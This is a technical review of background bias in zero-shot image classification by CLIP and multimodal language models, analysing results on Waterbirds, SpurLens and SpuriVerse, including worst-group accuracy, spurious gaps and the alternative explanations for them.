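# Background bias in zero-shot image classification by vision-language models

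## How zero-shot classification works and what counts as background bias

A vision-language model is a neural network that relates images to text. In zero-shot classification, it sorts photographs into classes it was not specifically trained on. The user supplies the class names or a question, and the model returns an answer. "Zero-shot" means that the user provides no labelled examples for the task. People use zero-shot classification for image search, content moderation, and labelling data in place of human annotators. A pseudo-label is a label assigned by one model and then used to train or test another.

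Background bias is a fault in zero-shot classification where the task is to label an object, but the scene behind the object changes the model's answer. For example, a model with this bias may call a sparrow a waterbird in front of a lake but identify the same sparrow correctly in front of a forest.

Background bias predates vision-language models. Beery and colleagues reported in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) that recognition systems correctly identified cows on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on beaches, and that systems did poorly on images from wildlife cameras at sites absent from their training data. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues showed that image classifiers can make accurate predictions from the background alone, and measured how much accuracy falls when a random background replaces one typical of the class.

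### Contrastive models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known contrastive model. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 or 1,024 of them in two common versions), and both kinds of embedding lie in one space, so that one can measure how close a picture is to a sentence. CLIP learned from more than 400 million images with captions from the web. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, write the probability that image i goes with caption j as

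P(caption j | image i) = exp(β vᵢ·uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β vᵢ·uₖ)

Here vᵢ is the embedding of the image and uⱼ is the embedding of the caption, both scaled to length one. The sum runs over all captions in a batch, and β is a constant. Training raises the probability of the caption that came with the image. Any feature of the image that helps identify that caption can raise this probability, whether the feature belongs to an object or its surroundings.

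To classify, the user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". The model embeds the descriptions and chooses the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

predicted class = the c that maximises cos(v, t(c)), where cos(v, t) = v·t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) turns the similarities into probabilities by dividing them by a constant, the temperature, and applying the softmax function. The temperature affects how confident the prediction is, but not which class has the highest probability.

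With two classes, the prediction depends only on the image's similarity to "landbird" minus its similarity to "waterbird". The image's single embedding encodes both the bird and the background, so a lake can shift this difference toward "waterbird" even when the bird is clearly visible. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar bias in CLIP's text encoder. They treated the embeddings of the class descriptions as the weights of a linear classifier and compared them with the embeddings of scene descriptions. The landbird description had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to land and 0.66 to water; the waterbird description had 0.70 to water and 0.65 to land.

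That is suggestive, but similarities between sentences do not prove that the scene in a photograph moves the image embedding in the same direction. Part of the lean may also come from the class names, since "landbird" and "waterbird" contain the scene words "land" and "water". Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, avoided this problem when they tested models on "urban" and "country" cars. They described the cars as compact cars, sedans, jeeps and pickups, without using words for the scenes.

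### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model such as GPT-4o, Qwen-VL or LLaVA works differently. In the open models, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and produces a vector for each. (LLaVA takes this encoder from CLIP.) A further network component converts the vectors into image tokens, which have the same format as the vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question, say "Is this a landbird or a waterbird?", and generates its answer one token at a time:

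P(answer | image, question) = Πₜ P(aₜ | image, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The model answers a question in text rather than making a fixed comparison between the image and class descriptions. The scene can influence the answer through the image tokens, and associations the language model learned from text may add to that influence. The wording of the question and the order of the options can also affect the answer. If the model replies "a mallard", someone has to count that as "waterbird".

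Many tests therefore ask a yes-or-no question about whether an object is present. The spurious gap measures how far a scene cue shifts the reply:

spurious gap = P(yes | cue present) − P(yes | cue absent)

One computes the gap separately for images that contain the object and images that do not. Among images without the object, a positive gap means that the scene produces false alarms. The gap does not measure answer bias, a model's tendency to favor one answer whatever the image shows. A model that outputs "yes" for every image has a gap of zero, even though it cannot distinguish images with the object from images without it.

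### Groups and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set out the framework that later work on these benchmarks uses. Each image has a class y and a spurious attribute a, a feature that often accompanies the class in the data but does not define it. Here, the attribute is usually the background. A group is one combination g = (y, a), so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Adding attributes multiplies the number of groups, so UrbanCars, a benchmark that pairs each car with a background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. A minority group is one whose class and background seldom occur together in a given dataset.

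accuracy(g) = correctly classified test images in g / all test images in g

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of accuracy(g) over all groups g

Sagawa and colleagues express the same idea as the largest expected loss in any group. The minimum is useful because an average can hide a group on which the model nearly always fails.

Detecting background bias requires comparing results for the same class across backgrounds, ideally with the same object in each. A low worst-group accuracy alone is not evidence of background bias, because a classifier that labels every picture "landbird" has a worst-group accuracy of zero whatever the background.

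### The Waterbirds benchmark

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which provides a species label and a pixel-level outline for each bird. They pasted each bird onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest) from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. Every other species counts as a landbird, including CUB's kingfishers, so some errors on the benchmark may reflect how it groups species rather than the background.

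In the training set 95 percent of waterbirds appear on water and 95 percent of landbirds on land. The two minority groups, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists them, are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024) gives the full counts:

| Split | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
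| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

The test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, but landbirds still make up 78 percent of the images. Sagawa and colleagues chose this design to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. If they had kept the 95 to 5 split, the test set would contain about 64 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy near 40 percent would have a standard error of about six percentage points. With the actual 642 images, the standard error is about two points.

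The design does not specify how to calculate average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight each test group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) does the same. Other researchers may count correct answers over the test images. The choice makes a large difference. For example, a hypothetical classifier might correctly label 95 percent of landbirds on land, 60 percent of landbirds on water, 40 percent of waterbirds on land and 90 percent of waterbirds on water. Its average accuracy would be 91.9 percent with training-set weights, 74.7 percent over the test images, and 71.3 percent with equal weights for each group. Its worst-group accuracy would be 40 percent in all three cases.

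Published averages differ in this way. For the same version of CLIP, Zhang and Ré report an average accuracy of 92.2 percent and Chuang et al. report 77.3 percent, with worst-group accuracies of 36.6 and 39.6 percent respectively. If Zhang and Ré had weighted the groups by raw test counts, the model would have needed to classify about 99 percent of the images in the other three groups correctly to average 92.2 percent, so they almost certainly used training-set weights. You et al. report an average of 90.81 percent, with 44.87 percent in the worst group, and describe the average as taken over the classes. It cannot be the plain mean of the two class accuracies on the standard test set, because with that worst-group accuracy the mean could not exceed 86.2 percent. It is best not to compare averages from different papers unless the weighting is known. Worst-group accuracies do not depend on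 the weights, so differences among them must have another source, such as the wording of the class descriptions.

Only 56 of those 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, but this cannot affect a zero-shot model's answers because the model is not trained on them. Zhang and Ré also note that it is not obvious in advance that zero-shot models should fail where models trained on these images fail. A group's rarity can matter to a zero-shot model only if the same pairing of bird and background is rare in its pretraining data. Outsiders cannot count how often each pairing appears in CLIP's pretraining data because OpenAI has not released it. Gulls on land must be fairly common in web photographs, though gulls in a bamboo forest presumably are not. Researchers therefore need to measure which group does worst for each model and each set of descriptions.

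### When the scene is fair evidence

Using the background is not always a mistake. Suppose a classifier has to choose between landbird (L) and waterbird (W) from the look of the object and from the scene. If the two are independent given the class, Bayes' rule gives

P(L | object, scene) / P(W | object, scene) = P(L)/P(W) × P(object | L)/P(object | W) × P(scene | L)/P(scene | W)

The odds for landbird are the prior odds times the object evidence times the scene evidence. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves this rule in logarithmic form, where the combined log-odds are the log-odds given the object plus the log-odds given the scene, minus the prior log-odds, which would otherwise be counted twice.

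Suppose the two classes are equally common, the object evidence favours landbird by 4 to 1, and the scene evidence favours waterbird by 10 to 1. The odds of landbird to waterbird are then 1 × 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, which is 2.5 to 1 for waterbird. If the bird is a landbird, the answer is wrong even though the object evidence favoured the correct class.

Among photographs where the prior and both kinds of evidence really have these values, five in seven show a waterbird, so "waterbird" is the best guess. Most people would guess the same for a small, blurred bird far out on a lake. The scene is fair evidence when the user wants the most probable label and the link between scene and class holds in the pictures being classified. If the task is to classify the object regardless of the scene, the calculation should leave out the scene term, and the odds in the example become 4 to 1 for landbird.

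A synthetic experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how a classifier can fail when the link between a feature and the label changes. One feature predicts the label with 75 percent accuracy everywhere. A second feature agrees with the label 95 and 70 percent of the time in two training sets, but only 10 percent of the time in the test set. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on the second feature and scored 9.9 percent. A method that aims to use only the stable feature scored 74.9 percent. The paper's own method used unlabelled test data to relearn how the second feature relates to the label, in effect reversing it, and scored 89.2 percent. Discarding an unreliable cue is therefore much safer than trusting it, and relearning how it relates to the label can be better still. Plain zero-shot classification does not include that relearning. As Sarridis and colleagues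 point out, it has no task-specific correction stage, so any link between scene and class that the model acquired in pretraining directly affects its predictions.

The independence assumption is plausible for Waterbirds, where each bird is a pasted cut-out that looks the same on any background. It is less plausible for ordinary photographs, where the scene can affect how the object looks. For example, water hides a swimming duck's legs. Multiplying the evidence from the object and the background as if they were independent can then give the wrong odds.

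The correct scene term is known for Waterbirds. In the training set, a water background favours waterbird by 19 to 1 (95 percent against 5). In the test set the odds are exactly 1 to 1, so a classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring the background.

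## Tests on images with pasted backgrounds

The Waterbirds benchmark pastes birds onto different backgrounds, so researchers can check whether a model's answers about one kind of bird change with the scene. Many papers report only the average and worst-group accuracy, but separating the effect of the scene from other errors requires the accuracy for all four combinations of bird type and background.

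### CLIP in 2022

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, published all four accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP, and for a second CLIP that they trained themselves on 12 million captioned images:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
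| CLIP trained on 12 million images | 80.2% | 48.1% | 38.8% | 71.7% |

On the mismatched background, OpenAI's model loses 18.2 points on waterbirds and 8.6 on landbirds. The other model loses 32.1 and 32.9.

OpenAI's CLIP scored 70.1 percent on its worst group here, much higher than the 36.6 to 44.9 percent reported in other papers. The version of CLIP may explain some of the difference, but the procedure was also unusual. CLIP normally reduces the whole image to one embedding. Ranasinghe and colleagues instead took a separate embedding at each location in the image and compared it with the names of waterbird and landbird species and the word "background". They ignored the locations closest to "background". Among the rest, they measured how well the waterbird locations matched the waterbird names and the landbird locations matched the landbird names, and took the better match as the answer.

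Ignoring the background locations should reduce the influence of the scene, though perhaps not by much, because the same paper shows that CLIP tends to assign the main object's label to every location in an image. The authors also warn that accuracy varies substantially with the choice of names, so the table is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

The gap remains with species names such as "Laysan Albatross" and "Painted Bunting", which largely avoid the scene words in "waterbird" and "landbird". Those scene words therefore can't be the only cause of the gap.

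### Three multimodal language models

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies ordinary photographs, using an automated pipeline that finds misleading scene cues. An appendix also reports Waterbirds tests on three open multimodal language models, which the table lists as LLaVA-v1.6 (7 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 Vision (11 billion) and just "Qwen". The last is probably Qwen2-VL, which the preceding appendix uses, although the paper also uses the newer Qwen3.5 elsewhere.

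The prompt begins with a definition. A bird counts as a waterbird if it is a seabird, for which the prompt lists eleven kinds from albatross to tern, or a waterfowl, for which it lists six, including the mallard and the grebe. It then asks "Is there a waterbird in the image?" and requests a yes or a no. It does not mention the background. The accuracies were:

| Group | Qwen | LLaVA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
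| Waterbird on water | 94.6% | 59.3% | 94.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 81.4% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Landbird on water | 64.0% | 77.4% | 39.0% |
| Landbird on land | 96.0% | 99.8% | 70.9% |

If background bias were the only problem, both minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) would score below both majority groups. Only Qwen fits that pattern. Llama does worse on landbirds on land than on waterbirds on land, and LLaVA does worse on waterbirds on water than on landbirds on water.

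The pattern is easier to read after converting each accuracy into the rate at which the model answers "yes, there is a waterbird". For waterbirds, this rate is the accuracy. For landbirds, "yes" is the wrong answer, so the rate is 100 minus the accuracy, assuming that the model always answered yes or no. Qwen's 64.0 percent on landbirds on water becomes a yes rate of 36.0 percent. Subtracting the rate on land from the rate on water gives the spurious gap for each kind of bird:

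| Model | Waterbird: yes on water | Waterbird: yes on land | Gap | Landbird: yes on water | Landbird: yes on land | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 13.2 | 36.0% | 4.0% | 32.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 46.1 | 22.6% | 0.2% | 22.4 |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 14.4 | 61.0% | 29.1% | 31.9 |

All six gaps are positive, so a water background makes every model answer "yes" more often, whichever kind of bird is shown. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even the smallest gap, Qwen's 13.2 points, would have a standard error of only about 1.8 points with the 642 test images in each waterbird group.

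### Separating the scene from answer bias

With two kinds of bird and two scenes, three averages summarise most of each row. Write r(bird, scene) for the yes rate:

scene effect = ½ [r(waterbird, water) − r(waterbird, land)] + ½ [r(landbird, water) − r(landbird, land)]

bird effect = ½ [r(waterbird, water) − r(landbird, water)] + ½ [r(waterbird, land) − r(landbird, land)]

mean yes rate = the average of r over the four groups

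A perfect classifier would have a scene effect of 0, a bird effect of 100 and a mean yes rate of 50, because waterbirds make up two of the four groups. A mean far from 50 indicates answer bias. The three models come out as follows:

| Model | Scene effect | Bird effect | Mean yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.6 | 68.0 | 54.0% |
| LLaVA | 34.2 | 24.9 | 23.9% |
| Llama | 23.2 | 42.1 | 66.1% |

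LLaVA's answers depend more on the background than on the bird. It also has a strong bias toward answering "no". When a waterbird is shown on water, the bird and the background both favour "yes", but LLaVA still answers "no" 40.7 percent of the time, so the background cannot explain those errors.

Qwen and Llama have almost the same scene effect, but Llama is much less accurate. It distinguishes the two kinds of bird less well, and it leans toward "yes". Llama answers "yes" 29.1 percent of the time for a landbird on land, even though nothing in the picture suggests a waterbird. Removing the background's influence entirely would not fix those errors.

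Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the error on the same split comes from the background. The worst group for both Qwen and Llama is landbirds on water. Qwen misclassifies 36.0 percent of these images but only 4.0 percent of landbirds on land, so the water background accounts for nearly all of its errors in the worst group. Llama misclassifies 61.0 percent on water and 29.1 percent on land, so the water accounts for only about half. LLaVA's worst group is waterbirds on land. It misclassifies 86.8 percent of these images and 40.7 percent of waterbirds on water, so the land background also accounts for only about half of the errors.

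Averages can be even more misleading, because the ranking of two models can depend on how the groups are weighted. With the training-set weights that Sagawa and colleagues use, LLaVA would average 89.0 percent and Llama 74.9 percent. LLaVA's lead comes from landbirds on land, which make up 73 percent of the training set. A model can get all of these right by always answering "no". With equal weights for each group, Llama leads with 71.0 percent to LLaVA's 62.4 percent.

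One should also be careful in comparing the two gaps within a row. Llama's gap is 14.4 points for waterbirds and 31.9 for landbirds, which seems to suggest that the scene matters twice as much for landbirds. But Llama already answers "yes" to 79.9 percent of waterbirds on land, so the rate has little room to rise. In odds the difference disappears. Moving from land to water raises Llama's odds of "yes" from 4.0 to 16.7 for waterbirds, a factor of 4.2, and from 0.41 to 1.56 for landbirds, a factor of 3.8. This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts when the scene is a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. It does not hold for every model. Qwen's factors are 4.0 for waterbirds and 13.6 for landbirds, so for Qwen the scene does seem to count for more when the bird is a landbird. (These are odds for whole groups, which mix easy and difficult birds, so they are only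 a rough guide to what happens on a single image.)

### Newer and proprietary models

The models in that table are small, and they all date from 2024 if the Qwen row is Qwen2-VL. A limited search found no zero-shot results covering all four groups for a model released in 2026 or for any proprietary model. Hosseini and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but it does not appear in their Waterbirds table.

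*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2 percent for a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt image encoder, compared with an average accuracy of 75.3 percent. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report worst-group accuracies of 31.5 percent for CLIP and 38.0 percent for SAM 3, a segmentation model that they used as a zero-shot classifier. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6 percent in their test, but they prompted it to ignore the background.

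SAM 3's accuracy of 38.0 percent is close to Llama's 39.0 percent, and about half of Llama's errors in its worst group are unrelated to water. The same could be true of SAM 3, or the scene could explain nearly all of its errors. Publishing SAM 3's other three accuracies would be easy and would show which is true.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a four-group table for a different kind of test in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*. They collected 500 bird photographs that a multimodal model had misclassified as land or water birds, corrected the model on these, and then tested it on other photographs of the same species. The photographs have their original backgrounds and the model has received the right answers for related images, so the results do not show how the model would perform zero-shot.

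### Could something else produce the gaps?

Critics of Waterbirds have pointed out several obvious faults in its composite images. A fault can explain the results only if it makes models answer "waterbird" more often on water than on land, for both kinds of bird, rather than just lowering accuracy.

#### Unnatural images

A cut-out bird can have hard edges, the wrong lighting or an absurd size for its surroundings. Hosseini and colleagues worry that multimodal models may make mistakes on such images because they are synthetic, not because of any link between scene and class. That may well lower accuracy on all the pasted images. But the birds on water and the birds on land are both cut-outs, so pasting alone gives no reason for answers to differ between them.

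Two results support this. Ranasinghe and colleagues also built CLIPpy, a modified CLIP that combines image locations differently and had different initial training. On the same pasted images and with the same procedure, its gaps were 2.0 points for waterbirds and 4.1 for landbirds. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) reports that DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, scored at least 96.7 percent in every group of a rebuilt Waterbirds. DINOv2 has no text encoder of its own, so this result is not directly comparable with zero-shot CLIP's, but it does show that pasting leaves enough of the bird visible to classify it on either background.

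A subtler version of the objection, that birds might be harder to see in a bamboo forest than on open water, may explain part of the gaps but cannot explain all of them. A model that cannot see the bird would presumably answer "no", which would lower the yes rate on land for both waterbirds and landbirds. This could produce gaps in the observed direction, but if a bird were equally hard to see whichever class it belonged to, the two yes rates would shrink by the same proportion on land. Qwen's yes rate on land is 86 percent of its rate on water for waterbirds, but only 11 percent for landbirds. The corresponding figures are 85 and 48 percent for Llama, and 22 and 1 percent for LLaVA.

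#### Birds in the background photographs

The most serious objection is that some of the lake and ocean photographs already contain birds. If there are ducks on the lake behind a pasted sparrow, "yes" is the correct answer to "Is there a waterbird in the image?", but the benchmark counts it as an error. Unlike bad edges, this fault creates a gap in the same direction as the observed one.

Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds without the background photographs that contained birds. A CLIP model trained on public web images then scored 92.0 percent on waterbirds on water and 50.7 percent on waterbirds on land. It scored 94.8 percent on landbirds on land and 53.4 percent on landbirds on water. The gap is about 41 points for each kind of bird, so a large gap can occur even when the backgrounds contain no birds. Measuring the effect of removing those photographs would require the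 same model's scores on the original images.

The three multimodal models took the test without this precaution, but a calculation gives some idea of how far stray birds could explain their results. Suppose that the only thing that matters about a water background is whether it contains a waterbird that the model notices. Call the share of such photographs h, and assume that land backgrounds contain none. Then

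yes rate on water = yes rate on land + h × (1 − yes rate on land)

If stray birds alone caused the gaps, h would have to be 33 percent for Qwen's landbird figures and 71 percent for its waterbird figures. The two values should agree, because both kinds of bird have backgrounds from the same collection of lakes and oceans. They also differ for the other models, at 22 and 53 percent for LLaVA and 45 and 72 percent for Llama. Stray birds therefore cannot fully explain the gaps, unless the pasted bird changes how often the model detects the stray ones. They probably inflate the landbird gaps, so it would be reasonable to treat Qwen's 32 points as an upper estimate.

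#### Mislabelled species

Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) lists the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee among its seabirds. All three are land birds. The likely cause is a text search for "tern" that also matched "western" and "eastern". Waterbirds itself may not have this error, since Ranasinghe and colleagues, whose species lists follow Sagawa and colleagues, put the Eastern Towhee among the landbirds.

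CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so if Waterbirds does contain the labeling error, the three species would make up roughly 7 percent of its 2,663 waterbirds. A model that named every bird correctly would then score about 93 percent on waterbirds, so Qwen's 94.6 percent on water backgrounds would be about as high as could be expected.

Wrong labels cannot create a gap between backgrounds, however. The test set splits each class evenly between land and water, so towhees should appear on both about equally often, and a model that ignored the scene would be marked wrong on them at the same rate on either background. The wrong labels affect the gap only by mixing some landbirds into the waterbird groups. If Qwen classifies those birds the way it classifies other landbirds, its true gap for waterbirds would be about 12 points instead of 13.

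#### Not understanding the category

"Waterbird" is not an everyday word, and a model might wrongly exclude puffins or include kingfishers. The definition in the prompt should help, but LLaVA scored 59.3 percent on waterbirds on water, which suggests that a definition is not always enough. A list that includes "fulmar" helps with a photo of a fulmar only if the model can recognise the bird.

A model that cannot apply the category would show no gap if it guessed at random. It can show one if it relies on the scene when the bird is hard to classify, or if it treats "waterbird" as any bird near water. Either way, the gap is background bias, because the scene changes the answer. The objection does affect the remedy, since such a model may need to get better at recognising species or may just need a clearer question. Failure to apply the category also does not fully explain the gap in OpenAI's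 CLIP, which appeared even when the class descriptions were species names and did not mention the category.

#### Relevance to real photographs

The calculations above do not address another objection from Hosseini and colleagues, that Waterbirds was designed to test models trained on its own images, not zero-shot models. They doubt that results on such an artificial test carry over to practical use, but they still interpret the gaps in their own table as a clear sign of bias.

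An accuracy gap on Waterbirds seems to be good evidence that a background can change a model's answer, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. Half of the test birds are in the wrong kind of scene, such as a puffin in a bamboo forest, and few people who sort bird photographs will have many images like that.

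## Tests on ordinary photographs

Ordinary photographs avoid the hard edges and implausible scenes of pasted images, such as a puffin in bamboo, and any mismatch between object and background is one that a user could encounter. However, they make it harder to isolate the effect of the background. Waterbirds puts similar cut-outs on both land and water backgrounds, but an animal photographed in an unusual place may also be smaller, half hidden or in a different pose, and any of these can lower accuracy.

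### How SpurLens finds scene cues

Hosseini and colleagues built SpurLens so that nobody has to guess in advance which cues mislead a model. For a class such as fire hydrant, the pipeline has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear in pictures of a fire hydrant. Further questions to GPT-4 remove candidates that are part of the object, that almost always accompany it, or that a detector could not locate (sunlight, for example).
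2. OWLv2, an object detector that accepts any object name, searches every photograph for each remaining cue. The photograph's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence in any match, or zero if it finds none.
3. The pipeline sorts the photographs by this score and keeps the K highest and the K lowest. K is 100 for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object, and 50 for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by class.
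4. The model under test answers three wordings of "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" for each photograph. In the spurious gap, the top K count as "cue present" and the bottom K as "cue absent".
5. The pipeline keeps the cue with the largest gap and averages these gaps over all classes.

Hosseini and colleagues test models on photographs that all contain an object, to measure recognition, and on photographs that all lack it, to measure false alarms. Llama-3.2 recognised 96 percent of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83 percent of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. In photographs without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

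Each pair in the table below gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the strongest cue, then without it. The ImageNet columns cover 100 classes.

| Model | Recognition, COCO | Recognition, ImageNet | False alarms, COCO | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 / 80.1 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 12.1 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
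| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 9.0 / 0.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 / 67.6 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 5.2 / 0.2 |

On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's score falls from 88.0 to 67.6 percent when the cue is missing, and its false alarms rise from 1.4 to 11.2 percent when the cue is present. The paper's introduction highlights a 26-fold rise in false alarms for the same model on ImageNet. Because the starting rate there is only 0.2 percent, rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 21 and 35. The increase of five percentage points better indicates how many labels would be wrong.

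Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest model in the table. Its gaps are smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO but larger on ImageNet, so they show no clear progress. Hosseini and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because the pipeline searches for strong cues but may not find the worst one for each model.

### How much comes from picking the largest gap

The average gap is for the strongest cue found for each class, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. Picking the largest of many noisy measurements also produces a positive gap even when no cue matters.

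Hosseini and colleagues checked for this with a random baseline. For each class and model, they shuffled the photographs 16 times, computed a gap each time and kept the largest. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the 16 maximums. The table compares the gaps from the recognition test with this baseline, in percentage points. HardImageNet is a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong scene cues.

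| Model | COCO: SpurLens | COCO: random | ImageNet: SpurLens | ImageNet: random | HardImageNet: SpurLens | HardImageNet: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

The random gaps are about as large as sampling noise would produce. With 100 photographs at each end and an accuracy of 88 percent, a single random gap has a standard error of √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The largest of 16 such gaps averages about 1.8 standard errors above zero, or roughly 8 points. GPT-4o-mini is less accurate, so its gaps are noisier, and the same calculation gives about 10 points.

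On COCO, choosing the largest of several random gaps would produce more than half of the published figure. The remaining 6 to 10 points are only a rough estimate of the real effect, because noise adds less when one cue is much stronger than the others. The baseline may also be slightly low, since it picks from 16 rankings and the pipeline can pick from as many as 32. Even so, the largest of 32 random gaps would average between 9 and 10 points for the three open models, well below what SpurLens found. The COCO result therefore looks real, but Qwen2-VL's 5.9 points on HardImageNet are hardly distinguishable from noise.

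The choice of K matters less. The gap shrinks as K grows and levels off at around 60 photographs. Some shrinkage is expected, because a larger K includes less extreme photographs and averages out more noise.

### Why false alarms are better evidence than missed objects

SpurLens does not match photographs on the object's pose or how much of it is visible, so part of the recognition gap could come from the objects themselves. A fire hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may be lying on its side or half hidden behind a crate. Hosseini and colleagues had people check the cues, and these annotators agreed with the detector in 93 percent of cases on COCO and 89 percent on ImageNet. Gaps recomputed from human labels for 20 pairs of object and cue correlated with the original gaps at 0.988. These checks show that the detector finds the cues, but they do not address the size or pose of the object.

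Photographs without the object avoid this problem, since there is no object whose size or pose could vary. The main alternative explanation for false alarms is that some photographs do contain the object and COCO's annotators missed it. Hosseini and colleagues therefore excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from the false-alarm test. For the remaining classes, suppose that GPT-4o-mini recognises unlabelled objects 88 percent of the time and that its false-alarm rate is otherwise 1.4 percent. Missing labels would then explain a rate of 11.2 percent only if about 11 of every 100 photographs with the cue contained an unlabelled object. That seems too many for most classes, although a pipeline that searches for the largest gap will favour cues that occur with missing labels.

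The false alarms have no random baseline, but another test in the same paper uses cues that were not chosen based on the model's own mistakes. It compares random ImageNet photographs with those in Spurious ImageNet, an existing set with 75 photographs per class that contain a known cue but not the object. The false-alarm rate was 9.5 percent on the cue photographs and 1.1 percent on the random ones for Qwen2-VL, 11.0 and 2.1 for Llama, 12.5 and 2.2 for LLaVA, and 3.2 and 0.3 for GPT-4o-mini. These differences of 3 to 10 points are probably the most trustworthy numbers in the paper, and they remain when the prompt warns the model about the cue.

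### Benchmarks of questions about photographs

MM-SpuBench, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, also tests multimodal language models by asking questions about images from open datasets. Hosseini and colleagues adapted their measure from its definition of spurious bias. Under that definition, a model is biased if it recognises an object much more often in photographs with the cue than in photographs of the object generally. The two measures are related by

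P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object) = α × spurious gap

where α is the share of the object's photographs that lack the cue. Suppose the cue is missing from 10 percent of them and the gap is 20.4 points. The model's overall accuracy is then only 2 points below its accuracy with the cue, so someone who looked at overall accuracy would hardly notice a fault that causes one in five of the unusual photographs to go wrong.

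In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions in four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these attributions. In one case, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining.

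For each accepted question, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models, the newest of which were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On the 124 original images, all of them scored below the 40.7 percent expected from random guessing. The best score was 35.0 percent, by Qwen2.5-VL-7B according to the results table, though the text names other models. On the generated pictures with the cue, o4-mini scored 50.5 percent and o3 50.3 percent, compared with 83.7 and 85.1 percent on a random sample of questions from the same benchmarks.

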